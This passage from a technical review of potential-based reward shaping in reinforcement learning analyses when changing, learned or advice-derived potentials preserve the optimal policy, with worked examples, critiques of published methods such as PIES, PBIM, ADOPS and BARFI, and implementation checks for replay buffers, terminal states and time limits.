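The telescoping sum suggests that his warning is too strong if it concerns returns. The terms cancel on every individual run, wherever the potentials came from. A neural network, a human or a random number generator could have supplied them. When the agent arrives in a state, the program has already fixed the number that it will charge for leaving, so that number is the same for everything the agent might do next. This is true even if the agent's behaviour affects later potentials, because those cancel as well. With matched timing and the conditions on bounds and final states,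 shaping cannot change which policy has the highest return in the original problem. (This holds within one episode. An agent that counted reward across episodes could gain by lowering the potential of the next starting state, but ordinary learners don't do that.)

The warning is justified if it concerns what a learner converges to. The correct shaped value, Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s, t), changes whenever the potential does, but the learner keeps one entry per action and updates each at a different time. Suppose two actions in s both end the episode, a with a reward of 1 and b with a reward of 0.9. An agent with a learning rate of 1 last tried a when Φ(s) was 0.5 and last tried b when it was 0.2. Its table holds 0.5 for a and 0.7 for b, so it prefers b, the worse action. If the potential then stops changing, trying both actions again corrects the error.

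If the potential depends on the learner, the error can last forever. Take the same two actions and let Φ(s) be 1 at the start of an episode if a has the higher value in the table, and 0 if b does. This rule is artificial, but it keeps the potential bounded and the timing matched.

| Action the table prefers | Φ(s) | Total reward for a | Total reward for b |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |

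Action a is better by 0.1 in both rows, as the theorem requires. Suppose a Q-learner has a learning rate of 0.1 and picks a random action 10% of the time. While it prefers b, its entry for b stays near 0.9, and its occasional tries of a slowly raise the entry for a towards 1. As soon as the entry for a passes 0.9, the potential switches to 1. The next time the agent takes a, it gets a shaped reward of 0, the entry for a drops to about 0.82, and the agent prefers b again. Getting that entry back above 0.9 takes about six more random tries of a, or around 120 episodes. The agent therefore prefers the better action only about 1% of the time, and a smaller learning rate doesn't help.

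This learner tries every action indefinitely and its rewards are bounded. But Q-learning's convergence theorem also assumes that the average reward for an action in a given state doesn't depend on the learner's current estimates, and here it does. If the table had separate entries for Φ(s) = 0 and Φ(s) = 1, the agent would learn that a is better in both cases. This is Bahrpeyma's enlarged problem. It is easy to handle with two possible potentials, but if a large network computed the potential, the agent's state would have to include all of the network's weights.

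Useful potentials rarely cause this kind of failure, and there are at least two ways to rule it out. The potential can settle, as Laud required, so that later updates to every action use the same number. Or it can keep changing around a steady average that is the same whichever action the agent takes, as in Devlin and Kudenko's maze. Laud's condition was therefore sufficient but not necessary. For a potential that does neither, matched timing still preserves the ranking of policies by return, but whether the agent finds the best policy depends on the learning algorithm and must be proved separately.

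## Stored experience, outdated values and episode endings

A learner with a replay buffer stores each transition and samples it many times, often after the potential has changed. The buffer in Adamczyk and colleagues' Atari experiments held 100,000 transitions. The telescoping sum adds up the shaping rewards of one run in order, but sampling from a buffer mixes steps from many runs. The theorem for changing potentials therefore doesn't determine which shaping reward an old transition should get.

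### Shaping rewards in the replay buffer

The program can keep the shaping reward that the agent originally received, recompute both terms with the current potential, or recompute only the arrival term, γΦ(s′), and keep the old departure term. The third is an easy mistake, because the learner has to evaluate s′ again anyway to compute its target.

Suppose an agent in state s can end the episode immediately with a reward of 1, or pass through state m and collect the same reward one step later. With γ = 0.9, the direct route is worth 1 and the detour 0.9. The potential is always 0 at s and at the end of the episode. At m, it was 0.2 when the agent took the detour and has since risen to 0.8.

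| Shaping reward in replay | Reward for entering m | Reward for leaving m | Learned value of the detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept as received | 0.18 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Only the arrival term recomputed | 0.72 | 0.8 | 1.44 |
| Both terms recomputed | 0.72 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Recomputing only the arrival term makes the detour look better than the direct route. The learner adds a potential of 0.8 for entering m but subtracts only 0.2 for leaving, so 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 never cancels. Bahrpeyma points out that the telescoping argument then fails. In effect, the agent gets a bonus for visiting any state whose potential has risen since the learner stored the transition.

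Keeping the old rewards gives the right answer here only because both steps of the detour come from the same run. Q-learning also combines steps from different runs. Suppose that in an early run the agent entered m from somewhere else, when its potential was 0.2, and left by the exit worth 1. In a later run it entered m from s, when the potential was 0.8, and left by a worse exit. Timing was matched in both runs, but the learner now combines the later step into m, worth 0.72, with the best step out of m, worth 0.8, and again values the detour at 1.44.

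Bahrpeyma says the drawback of keeping old rewards is that they give the learner a moving target. The example shows that the learner can also settle on a wrong answer. Even if the potential never changes again, the error remains until the old transition leaves the buffer or newer tries of the good exit outweigh it.

Recomputing both terms, as BSRS already does, avoids this problem because every transition in the buffer then uses the same potential and the 1999 theorem applies. The original shaping reward is lost, which Bahrpeyma counts as a disadvantage, but the learner has no further use for it and a program can log it separately.

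The main drawback is that the learner's target values keep changing. When the potential of m rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the correct shaped value of every action in m falls by 0.6. A network has to learn this drop as well as the differences between actions, which may be much smaller. If the potential changes again before the network catches up, the network has to adjust again.

Some learners add up the rewards of several consecutive steps before using a value estimate. Bahrpeyma notes that each step then needs its own matched pair of potentials, or the program must recompute all the potentials with one version of the potential function.

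### Recomputation in practice

Müller and Kudenko's *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) describes a method that learns a potential from a vision-language model's preferences between images and uses it to train simulated robot arms. Every 4,000 steps, the program retrains the potential and recomputes the shaping rewards stored in a buffer of up to 200,000 transitions. Without the recomputation, a full buffer could contain rewards from about 50 versions of the potential.

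Bahrpeyma objects that Müller and Kudenko don't make clear whether they recompute one term or both, and that the theorem they cite for changing potentials wouldn't directly apply in either case. They probably recompute both, because their formula for the shaping reward uses the same potential in both terms. If so, as with BSRS, the 1999 theorem applies to each version of the potential but not to the learner's progress from one version to the next.

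Their learner did better than one with only the sparse task reward on all seven tasks, though only slightly on the two where the model's preferences were no better than chance. They ran each learner five times per task. No comparison kept the old shaping rewards, so the separate effect of recomputing them is unknown. The sparse-reward learner also had a buffer of 1,000,000 transitions, enough to hold the whole training run. Some of the difference could therefore come from the shaped learner's smaller buffer, which held more recent experience.

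Müller and Kudenko acknowledge that frequent changes to the shaping reward "may hinder convergence". Bahrpeyma found no controlled study that compares ways of storing shaping rewards. Such a study would need to give each learner the same sequence of potentials and the same buffer size.

Bahrpeyma also suggests changing the potential only at set intervals and emptying the buffer each time, or limiting how fast the potential can change. Emptying the buffer at every retraining would have left Müller and Kudenko's learner with at most 4,000 transitions. Slowing the change reduces the errors but doesn't remove them. Learners that don't reuse old experience avoid the storage problem, but their rewards still change during training.

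### Outdated Q-values

Even without a replay buffer, a changing potential can leave a table of Q-values out of date, because each entry reflects the potential when the agent last tried that action. How long the error lasts depends on whether the potential has fallen or risen. (The following example and analysis are original, not taken from the literature.)

Suppose state s has two actions that both end the episode, a with a reward of 2 and b with a reward of 1. The learning rate is 1. The agent last tried a when Φ(s) was 5. Φ(s) has since fallen to 0, and the agent has tried b again.

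| Action | True value | Φ(s) when last tried | Stored value | Correct value now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 5 | −3 | 2 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A greedy agent now chooses b every time. Trying b only confirms its value of 1, so the agent never discovers that the value of a is out of date. If it picks a random action 10% of the time, it tries a on about one visit in 20. At a learning rate of 1, one try corrects the value. At a learning rate of 0.1, a needs 16 tries to overtake b, or about 320 visits to s. The softmax rule can also make the correction slow. With its temperature, which controls how random the choices are, set to 1, the rule would pick a 1.8% of the time, compared with 73% if the values were correct.

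A rising potential has the opposite effect. Suppose the table holds the correct values, 2 for a and 1 for b, and Φ(s) rises from 0 to 5. The agent tries a, and the value of a drops to −3. Now b looks better, so the agent tries b, and its value drops to −4. Both values are then up to date, and a is ahead again. When outdated values are too high, the agent tries those actions again, as it does with optimistic starting values, although some of those actions are bad.

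A potential based on value estimates that start at zero tends to rise if rewards are positive and fall if every step carries a penalty. Fading out a positive potential also lowers it, so a schedule meant to make training safer can leave good actions with values that are too low.

Whenever a state's potential changes, a learner with a table can avoid outdated values by adding the old potential minus the new one to every entry for that state. Just after the potential fell from 5 to 0, before the agent tried b again, entries that were correct for the old potential would have been −3 for a and −4 for b. Adding 5 gives 2 and 1, the correct values for the new potential.

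This correction also removes any guidance from later changes in the potential. If both terms of the shaping reward use the current potential, then by Wiewiora's argument the corrected table always equals an unshaped learner's table minus the current potential. An agent that chooses actions by the differences between Q-values then behaves as if the potential had never changed. A changing potential can therefore guide a tabular learner's exploration only because some stored values are out of date. The correction is most useful when shaping stops, because the agent no longer needs the guidance.

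### Potentials in terminal states

If the potential is not zero when an episode ends, the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) can change which policy is best. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, requires a zero potential wherever an episode ends, including for potentials that change during training.

Suppose an agent in state s can leave through an exit worth 0 or enter a goal worth 1. The learned potential is 2 at the exit and 0 at the goal, and γ is 0.9. With shaping, the exit yields 0.9 × 2 − Φ(s) = 1.8 − Φ(s) and the goal yields 1 − Φ(s), so the agent prefers the exit by 0.8. Setting the exit's potential to zero makes the goal better by 1, as it is without shaping.

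Giving all endings the same nonzero potential can still change the best policy if γ is below 1. With γ = 0.9 and a potential of 2 at every ending, ending the episode on the first step without a task reward adds 1.8 to the return. Reaching a reward of 1 on the tenth step adds only 0.9⁹ + 2 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 1.08, so the agent would end the episode immediately. Grześ shows that a shared constant is safe in tasks without discounting where every run reaches a goal.

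He had earlier proposed setting the final shaping reward to zero, but this doesn't work either. An agent that enters a state with potential 2 just before the exit gets a shaping reward of 1.8 for arriving, and a final shaping reward of zero doesn't cancel it. The final potential has to be zero instead, so that the shaping reward on the last step is −Φ(s).

Learned potentials can easily violate this condition. A terminal state has no outgoing transitions, so temporal-difference learning never trains its value directly. A neural network may give a terminal state a high potential because it resembles the states just before it. Standard code omits a terminal state's value from the training target, but the shaping reward needs a separate rule for that state's potential.

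The same problem can arise when several agents learn together. Grześ shows that in the two-agent game Devlin and Kudenko used, a large enough potential at the ending worth −10 creates a new Nash equilibrium there. He also applies the argument to R-max, whose planner treats insufficiently explored states as endings with an optimistic value. He concludes that potentials there only need to be non-negative, a weaker condition than the admissibility Asmuth, Littman and Zinkov required.

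A non-zero terminal potential can go unnoticed in a numerical test. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026) tests policy invariance on an environment with three states, the last of them terminal, and γ = 0.9. Setting every potential to 1 lowered the value of the best policy from 0.9 to 0.71. Setting only the terminal potential to zero would have given −0.1. The difference of 0.81 is the discounted potential of the terminal state, which the paper describes as a vanishing remainder.

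Their test still passed because they checked only which policy was best. The environment had a single terminal state, and a positive potential there encouraged the agent to finish the task, which was already the best policy. If the terminal potential were −2 and the others 0, finishing would be worth −0.72 and moving back and forth between the other two states would be worth −0.47, so the agent would avoid finishing.

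### Time limits

Programs often stop a run after a fixed number of steps, even though the task could continue. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish limits that are part of the task from limits that only make training more convenient. When a run ends at the second kind of limit, they recommend that the learner still add the estimated value of the last state to its target, as it would in the middle of a run.

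| Why the run stopped | Potential of the last state | Estimated value of the last state |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reached a true ending | 0 | Leave out |
| A time limit that belongs to the task | 0 | Leave out |
| A time limit used only for training | Keep | Include |

When a time limit is only a convenience and not part of the task, the update target should include both the last state's potential and its learned value, because shaping has already lowered that value by the potential. Setting the potential to zero while including the value estimate would make the target too low by γΦ(s′), which is 1.8 when γ = 0.9 and Φ(s′) = 2. Keeping the potential but leaving out the value estimate would give the agent extra reward for being in a promising state when time runs out.

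Grześ applies his zero rule to every state where a run stops, including when it stops at a time limit. This is right for a learner that counts no reward after the stop, but not for one that includes an estimate of later reward.

If the time limit is part of the task, the agent also needs to know how much time is left. Pardo and colleagues illustrate this with a task in which a jump brings a reward of 1 but leads to a trap that gives a reward of -1 on every later step. The best policy is to jump on the last step, which an agent can't learn without knowing the remaining time. A potential for such a task can depend on that time too.

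Their experiments show that handling time limits correctly matters even without shaping. A simulated one-legged robot trained only in 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps when the learner included the value of the last state. In a grid task with a 200-step limit, when the learner treated time limits as true endings, performance fell quickly as the replay buffer grew. With the correct treatment, buffer size made almost no difference. They explain that the agent's behaviour affects how often runs time out, so old transitions become misleading as the agent improves. The buffer therefore needs to record why each run stopped.

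Müller and Kudenko set terminal potentials to zero, but all their episodes stop at a time limit of 280 or 500 steps, so their rule has an effect only if the program counts the limit as an ending. Adamczyk and colleagues ended training episodes on Atari whenever the agent lost a life, although the game continued. The learner treats the loss of a life as a true ending, so the potential there must be zero. Ending episodes this way also makes the training task slightly different from the game, with or without shaping.

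### Checks for an implementation

The simplest check is to record the shaping rewards over each complete run and take their discounted sum. If the run reached a true ending, the sum should be −Φ(s₀), apart from rounding. If it was cut off by a limit set for convenience, the sum should be γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the potential changes during the run, the check should use the values the program looked up when the agent arrived in each state.

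This check would expose a mismatch in Hounwanou and colleagues' published algorithm, which uses a language model's score for the current subgoal as the potential. Suppose the agent finishes a subgoal in a state that scores 1 for the old subgoal and 0.1 for the next. The algorithm uses 1 as the state's potential when the agent arrives but 0.1 when it leaves, so with γ = 0.9 the agent gains 0.81 in discounted reward. They trained with shaping switched off, so the mismatch could not have affected their results.

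The check can also catch errors from clipping, which limits rewards to a fixed range, such as −1 to 1. Suppose a state has potential 3, its neighbors have potential 0, and γ = 0.9. Entering the state should give a shaping reward of 2.7 and leaving it −3, which cancel after discounting. If the task reward is 0, clipping the combined reward changes these to 1 and −1, leaving a discounted total of 0.1. Clipping the task reward before adding the shaping reward avoids this. Rescaling the combined reward by a factor that changes during training can cause a similar error, so the check should total the rewards after any such processing.

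Replay needs a separate check, in which the program draws stored transitions, computes γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) from one version of the potential, and compares the result with the shaping reward in the training target. This catches the mistake of recomputing only γΦ(s′). The sample should include transitions where the episode truly ended and transitions where it reached a time limit.

A small environment with several endings can test the rest of the code. Comparing the returns of all policies from the same starting state is better than only identifying the best policy. In Hounwanou and colleagues' test, setting every potential to 1 lowered the value of the best policy by 0.19 and the values of policies that never finish by 1. Correct shaping would have lowered them all by the same amount.

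To look for outdated values, an implementer can freeze the potential late in training and let the agent keep exploring. If the agent's preferred actions then change, some of its values may have been out of date, although ordinary learning could also explain the change. Bahrpeyma recommends comparing against frozen potentials, testing with a deliberately misleading one, and measuring performance by the task reward throughout.

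### Neural networks

These checks can't rule out problems caused by the neural network. The network has to approximate values that the potential has shifted, and its errors may differ between actions. If the potential jumps by 5 between two similar states where the best action's value is only 0.1 above the next best, an error of just over 2% of the jump can reverse the ranking of those two actions.

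A network update for one state also changes the values of others, so experience in other states might correct an outdated value or make it worse. The tabular analysis of rising and falling potentials may therefore not hold. If the potential comes from the value network, the network's errors also feed back into its own training reward. Bahrpeyma notes that existing theorems don't cover this feedback when the learner combines function approximation, off-policy data and targets based on its own estimates.

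## Turning an arbitrary reward into a potential

People with useful knowledge of a task often know which action to take but not how promising each state is. For example, someone teaching an agent to balance a pole on a cart can advise it to move the cart in the direction the pole leans. The simplest way to use this advice is to give the agent extra reward for following it, but extra reward led Randløv and Alstrøm's agent to ride its bicycle in circles. In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015) proposed a method that converts any extra reward into a potential during training. They claimed that this preserves policy invariance.

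### Advice as a second value function

The potential in this method depends on the action as well as the state, an extension that Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan had introduced in 2003. The shaping reward becomes

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a),

where a′ is the action the agent takes in s′.

Potentials over state-action pairs are awkward to write by hand. Suppose an expert wants to encourage action a in state s and sets Φ(s, a) to 1 and all other potentials to 0. Without discounting, the agent gets a shaping reward of 0 − 1 = −1 for taking the action, so the potential discourages it.

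Harutyunyan and colleagues start instead from the extra reward that the expert wants to give, R†(s, a), and look for a potential that produces it. Setting F equal to R† and rearranging gives

Φ(s, a) = −R†(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′).

This is the Bellman equation for a value function with reward −R†, so the agent can learn Φ in the same way as it learns other values. After each move, it updates a second table with learning rate β:

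Φ(s, a) ← Φ(s, a) + β[−R†(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)].

The agent trains its main Q-table with SARSA on the task reward plus F. To compute F, it takes Φ(s′, a′) from the updated Φ table and Φ(s, a) from the Φ table before the update. This method is called dynamic potential-based advice.

Harutyunyan and colleagues prove that once Φ has converged under a fixed policy, the average shaping reward for each action equals R†. Because the policy changes during training, they also require Φ to learn much faster than Q. They rely on the telescoping sum for policy invariance. The sum leaves −Φ₀(s₀, a₀), the initial potential of the first state and action, which is zero if the table for Φ starts at zero.

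These two results are hard to reconcile. If the average shaping reward equals R†, the agent is in effect training on R + R†, where R† can be any bounded reward, including one that leads the agent to ride a bicycle in circles.

### Two tests with good advice

The first test was a 20 × 20 grid with a reward for reaching the opposite corner and an extra reward of 1 for every move right or down. An agent that received the extra reward directly got worse over time because it found a cycle of moves that kept earning that reward. With dynamic potential-based advice, the agent learned significantly faster than without shaping.

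In the cart-pole test, the agent got an extra 0.1 for pushing the cart in the direction the pole was leaning. An episode ended when the pole fell or after 10,000 steps. The table gives the average number of steps in the last tenth of training, over 50 runs.

| Learner | Best γ for each learner | γ = 0.8 for all |
|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 5,115 | 5,115 |
| Extra reward added directly | 9,511 | 6,357 |
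| Extra reward used as the potential | 8,618 | 80 |
| Fixed potential based on the pole's angle | 9,860 | 3,745 |
| Dynamic potential-based advice | 9,982 | 8,662 |

Dynamic potential-based advice worked best with γ = 0.4. At that value, a fall ten steps ahead counts for only about a ten-thousandth of its penalty, so the agent must have relied heavily on the advice, and it did well because the advice was good. Neither test used bad advice, so they don't show whether the method protects the agent from it.

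### Why the guarantee fails

Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found the error in the proof. The leftover term −Φ₀(s₀, a₀) applies only to the first action the agent takes. For a choice at a later time t, the sum has to start at t, which gives

shaped Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φₜ(s, a).

Starting the table at zero doesn't help, because Φₜ has changed by then. The amount subtracted here depends on the action, so it can change which action looks best, whereas a potential over states alone subtracts the same amount for every action.

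Suppose actions a and b both end the episode and earn task rewards of 1 and 0.8, and a misguided expert adds 0.5 for b. The potential after the episode ends is 0.

| Action | Task reward | Settled Φ | Shaping reward | Shaped value | Shaped value + Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| b | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.8 |

The agent learns to prefer b, the worse action. With β = 0.1, trying b five times lowers its potential to about −0.205, so from the sixth try on, b brings more shaped reward than a.

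Matched timing holds here, and the shaping rewards still cancel over a whole run. If the agent arrives in s and then takes b, the reward for the step into s includes γΦ(s, b), which is −0.45 for γ = 0.9. This cancels the later bonus of 0.5 for taking b, which is discounted to 0.45. But the learner assigns the −0.45 to the action that led to s. When it compares a and b in s, it counts only the rewards that follow, so b keeps its full bonus.

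Behboudian and colleagues tested bad advice, an extra reward of 1 for moving away from the goal, in a 2 × 2 grid with a reward of 1 at the goal and γ = 0.3. Over 50 runs, the agent with dynamic potential-based advice did not converge to the best policy, and more exploration early in training did not help. We should expect this from an agent trained on R + R†, because from a cell beside the goal, stepping away and back forever has a return of 1/(1 − 0.3²), or about 1.10, while finishing has a return of 1.

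### The repair and its cost

To correct this, the agent adds the current Φ(s, a) back to its Q-values when it chooses an action. The last column of the table shows that this restores the right order. In the 2 × 2 grid, the corrected agent learned the best policy despite the bad advice.

But when the advice was good, the corrected agent learned more slowly than one without shaping. Behboudian and colleagues explain that a positive extra reward makes Φ increasingly negative. The agent's Q-values still reflect the older, less negative Φ, so adding the latest Φ penalises the recommended action.

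Adding the two update rules together shows how little of the advice survives. Let W = Q + Φ be the corrected value that the agent uses to choose. After each move, W(s, a) changes by

α[R + γW(s′, a′) − W(s, a)] + the latest change in Φ(s, a).

The first part is an ordinary SARSA update on the task reward, so advice affects the agent's choices only through changes in Φ. Since Φ learns from −R†, the first changes go against the advice. If the expert gives 0.5 for an action and β is 0.1, trying the action for the first time lowers its corrected value by 0.05, not counting the effect of any task reward.

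### Biasing the choice of action

Behboudian and colleagues proposed an alternative, policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES), that leaves the reward alone. The agent learns Q from the task reward only and learns Φ from −R† in a separate table, as before. When it isn't exploring at random, it chooses the action with the highest

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a).

Since −Φ estimates the discounted extra reward to come, this favours actions that lead to more of it. The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero. In the two-action example, the bias makes the agent prefer b while ξ is above 0.4, which lasts 30 episodes when C = 50.

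Once ξ is zero, the agent is an ordinary SARSA learner with a head start. It converges to the best policy under SARSA's usual conditions, provided it still has enough time and exploration to correct what it learned while following the advice. Its Q-values contain no shaping reward to remove, but they reflect the biased behaviour until the agent updates them.

PIES learned the best policy in the 2 × 2 grid with both good and bad advice. With good advice, it also learned faster than plain SARSA, slightly in that grid and more clearly in the 20 × 20 grid and cart-pole. But Behboudian and colleagues chose C to suit the advice, using 50 for good advice and 5 for bad in the small grid. Someone who doesn't know how good the advice is can't make that choice in advance. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that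 a fixed schedule wastes experience on bad advice and may drop good advice too soon. It proposes making the choice during training with a bandit algorithm, which learns by trial which option gives the most reward.

### Paying a bonus and taking it back

Exploration bonuses are harder to convert than advice because they change as the agent becomes familiar with its environment, so a table of Φ-values can't be expected to settle. For example, random network distillation (RND) gives a bonus wherever one neural network fails to predict the output of a second, fixed random network, which usually happens in unfamiliar states.

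Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, give the agent these bonuses as usual and then subtract all of them on the last step of the episode. They scale up each subtraction to make up for discounting. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent gets bonuses of 0.2 and 0.1 on the first two steps of a four-step episode. The penalty on the last step is then 0.2/0.9³ + 0.1/0.9², or about 0.40. Discounted to the first step, the penalty and the bonuses both total 0.29.

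This method, potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM), requires episodes that end and bonuses that don't depend on later actions. At any point, the bonuses still to come will cancel out by the end of the episode, and the agent can no longer change the ones it has already received. The amount still to be subtracted for those past bonuses is therefore the same whatever the agent does next. The second requirement rules out bonuses for "empowerment", which measures how much the agent's future actions can influence what happens.

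Forbes and colleagues see the late penalty as an advantage because the agent takes longer to learn that it cancels the bonuses, which can guide exploration until then. But the agent may also learn that states near the end of an episode are bad, even though one of them may be the goal. A normalised version reduces this problem by subtracting the average bonus from each bonus.

Both versions of PBIM were tested in DoorKey, a grid task in which the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. With the largest bonus tried, normalised PBIM converged after 1.26 million steps, compared with 6.07 million for the unconverted bonus, and its final episodes were shorter (51 steps instead of 62). The version without normalisation never converged, and neither did an agent without a bonus. At the smallest bonus size, the unconverted bonus converged slightly faster than normalised PBIM. These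 figures appear to come from one training run per setting, so small differences mean little.

*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) generalised the method so that the program can subtract a bonus earlier, or over several steps. Generalized reward matching (GRM) uses a function m(t, t′) that gives the fraction of the bonus from step t′ to subtract at step t. The fractions for each bonus must add up to 1, and the program must not subtract any of a bonus before adding it. As before, the bonuses must not depend on later actions.

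If the program takes back each bonus one step later, GRM is the same as a changing potential with matched timing. The potential on arrival in a state is the bonus just received divided by γ, so the agent's next choice can't affect it. The potential is zero at the end of the episode.

### A test with long episodes

*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests these methods on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards. Agents trained with PBIM never scored a point. Episodes could last 4,500 steps and the discount factor for bonuses was 0.99, so the scaling on the final step could exceed 10¹⁹. After penalties of that size, the agents stopped moving.

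GRM worked best with a delay of one step, but it still scored significantly less than plain RND. Forbes and colleagues also adapted PIES to fade out the RND bonus by the middle of training. The agent did well at first, but as the bonus faded, its score fell and never recovered. These methods all leave the best policy unchanged, but the agents in this game were far from finding it.

### Correcting only the bonuses that change a choice

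PBIM and GRM make the total future bonus the same for every action, which is more than invariance requires. For instance, a bonus equal to the task reward doubles every return and leaves the best policy unchanged. GRM would cancel this bonus and any useful guidance it gave.

Forbes and colleagues' 2025 method, action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS), changes a bonus F only if it would alter how an action compares with the current policy. The learner estimates task values (Q_E and V_E) separately from the value of future bonuses (V_I), and computes

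Ω = V_E(s) − Q_E(s, a) + V_I(s) − γV_I(s′) − F.

If the action is worse than the current policy on the task reward, so that Q_E < V_E, the method adds min(0, Ω − ε) to the bonus, where ε is a tiny positive number. Otherwise it adds max(0, Ω).

In the two-action example, suppose the agent currently takes a, so V_E is 1 and V_I is 0. For b, Ω is 1 − 0.8 − 0.5 = −0.3. The method cuts b's bonus from 0.5 to just under 0.2, so b's total is just under 1 and a remains better. The method would leave a bonus of 0.1 unchanged, because b would still be worse than a.

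If the agent currently takes b, V_E is 0.8 and V_I is 0.5. The method then adds 0.3 to a, which makes both actions worth 1.3. This tie alone wouldn't make the agent switch. The proof therefore assumes that training never settles on a policy if a small change to it would be no worse under the old policy and strictly better under the new one. Switching from b to a is such a change.

ADOPS doesn't need episodes to end and places no condition on the original bonus, but unlike PBIM and GRM, it needs the learner's own value estimates to be accurate. Suppose the agent currently takes b and underestimates a's task reward as 0.7. ADOPS then treats a as the worse action and gives it no extra reward, so b scores higher, 1.3 to 1. The main proof uses exact values, and Forbes and colleagues extend it to neural networks only by assuming that the underlying learner converges with bounded errors.

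They also tested ADOPES, a version that phases in the correction during training, because early estimates are the least reliable. Both versions, and ADOPES with the bonus halved, scored significantly higher than GRM and PIES on Montezuma's Revenge. Only full-bonus ADOPES was significantly better than plain RND (p = 0.038, 20 runs each), which is weak evidence because three versions were compared with that baseline. The half-bonus version learned fastest, which suggests that the standard RND bonus was too large for this setup, but they did not report results for plain RND with a smaller bonus.

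## Learned rewards that give up the potential form

ADOPS and similar corrections remove the part of a bonus that would change the best policy. Another approach is to let the learned reward take any form, train agents on it, and have a program change the reward if the agents do badly at the task.

### Judging a reward by the policy it produces

This approach has two levels. An inner learner trains a policy on a learned reward r_φ, where φ stands for the reward's adjustable numbers, such as the weights of a neural network. An outer step measures how much task reward the policy earns and changes φ to raise that amount. If π_φ is the policy that the learner reaches by training on r_φ, and J is the expected task return, the outer problem is to

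choose φ to maximise J(π_φ).

Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, did this while the agent was running, by repeatedly changing φ a little in the direction that raises J. Their premise was that an agent with limited abilities may serve its designer better if its reward differs from the designer's own. For example, an agent that looks only one step ahead can't plan a route to a goal five steps away, but it can follow smaller rewards placed along the way. Policy invariance preserves the best possible policy, which such an agent might never find, whereas the two-level problem concerns the policy the agent does reach.

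### Learning how far to trust a shaping reward

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, assume that someone has already supplied a shaping reward f, which may be good or bad. The agent trains on

r(s, a) + z(s, a) f(s, a),

and the outer step learns the weight z, which starts at 1.

Because z affects the task return only through training, the program must estimate how a change in z would change the trained policy. Hu and colleagues tried three approximations. The first gives the weights to the policy as an extra input. The second computes how z affected the latest policy update, and the third also includes its effect on earlier updates.

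In the earlier example, two actions end the episode, with task rewards of 1 for a and 0.8 for b, and b also gets a misguided bonus of 0.5. With weight z on the bonus, b earns 0.8 + 0.5z in total, so the total reward favours b whenever z is above 0.4. A higher z makes the next update shift more probability towards b, which lowers the task return, so the outer step lowers z. Lowering z below 0 still helps, because a negative weight reduces b's total further and moves the policy to action a sooner. At z = −1, b earns 0.3, so a leads by 0.7, compared with 0.2 at z = 0.

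Hu and colleagues saw this happen on the cart-pole task. The task reward was −1 when the pole fell, and episodes lasted at most 200 steps. They added a harmful shaping reward of −0.1 for actions that reduced the pole's tilt. With continuous forces, two of their variants learned to balance the pole for about 180 steps, close to what the same learner achieved without shaping, and the third reached about 130. Adding the harmful reward directly and using dynamic potential-based advice both kept performance low throughout training. This is expected for dynamic potential-based advice, because it in effect trains on the sum of the two rewards.

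The learned weights became negative. When Hu and colleagues reused them to train a new policy, it learned faster and ended up better than the one trained without shaping. This test was easier than it sounds because the harmful reward was a helpful one with the wrong sign, so a single weight for all states was enough to correct it. The single weight also learned faster than weights that varied by state. The state-dependent weights did better when the shaping reward was helpful for a pole leaning right and harmful for one leaning left.

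The outer step also needs some task reward to learn from. Cart-pole provides it early, because an untrained policy soon drops the pole and gets −1. In a maze with one distant reward, every early policy gets a return of 0, so the outer step has no basis for preferring one weight over another.

### Learning the whole reward

In *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023) gave the outer step more freedom by learning a reward that sums a weighted task reward, a weighted shaping reward and a term learned from scratch. They argued that potentials offer too little benefit. For a simple policy-gradient learner, which adjusts its policy using the returns of complete episodes, they proved that a potential leaves the average update unchanged and can make individual updates noisier.

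The BARFI method also adjusts the inner learner's discount factor and penalises high discount factors. If a short-sighted learner can reach a good policy with a given reward, that reward must indicate good actions promptly. The outer step still uses the designer's discount factor to measure J.

BARFI trains the inner policy until it stops changing, at which point the average update is zero. If the reward then changes slightly, the policy has to change until the average update is zero again. BARFI uses this condition to calculate how the trained policy depends on the reward without storing the training history, which requires the inner learner to converge.

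Gupta and colleagues tested BARFI with good and bad advice on cart-pole, where the score is the number of steps, and on Mountain Car, where 1 is roughly the best possible return.

| Training reward | Cart-pole, good advice | Cart-pole, bad advice | Mountain Car, good advice | Mountain Car, bonus for speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARFI | 487.2 | 475.5 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Task reward plus advice | 498.9 | 9.04 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
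| Advice used as a potential | 8.98 | 500 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With bad advice, adding the two rewards produced an agent that dropped the pole after nine steps, while BARFI kept it up for 475.5 steps. With good advice, BARFI did slightly worse than adding the rewards.

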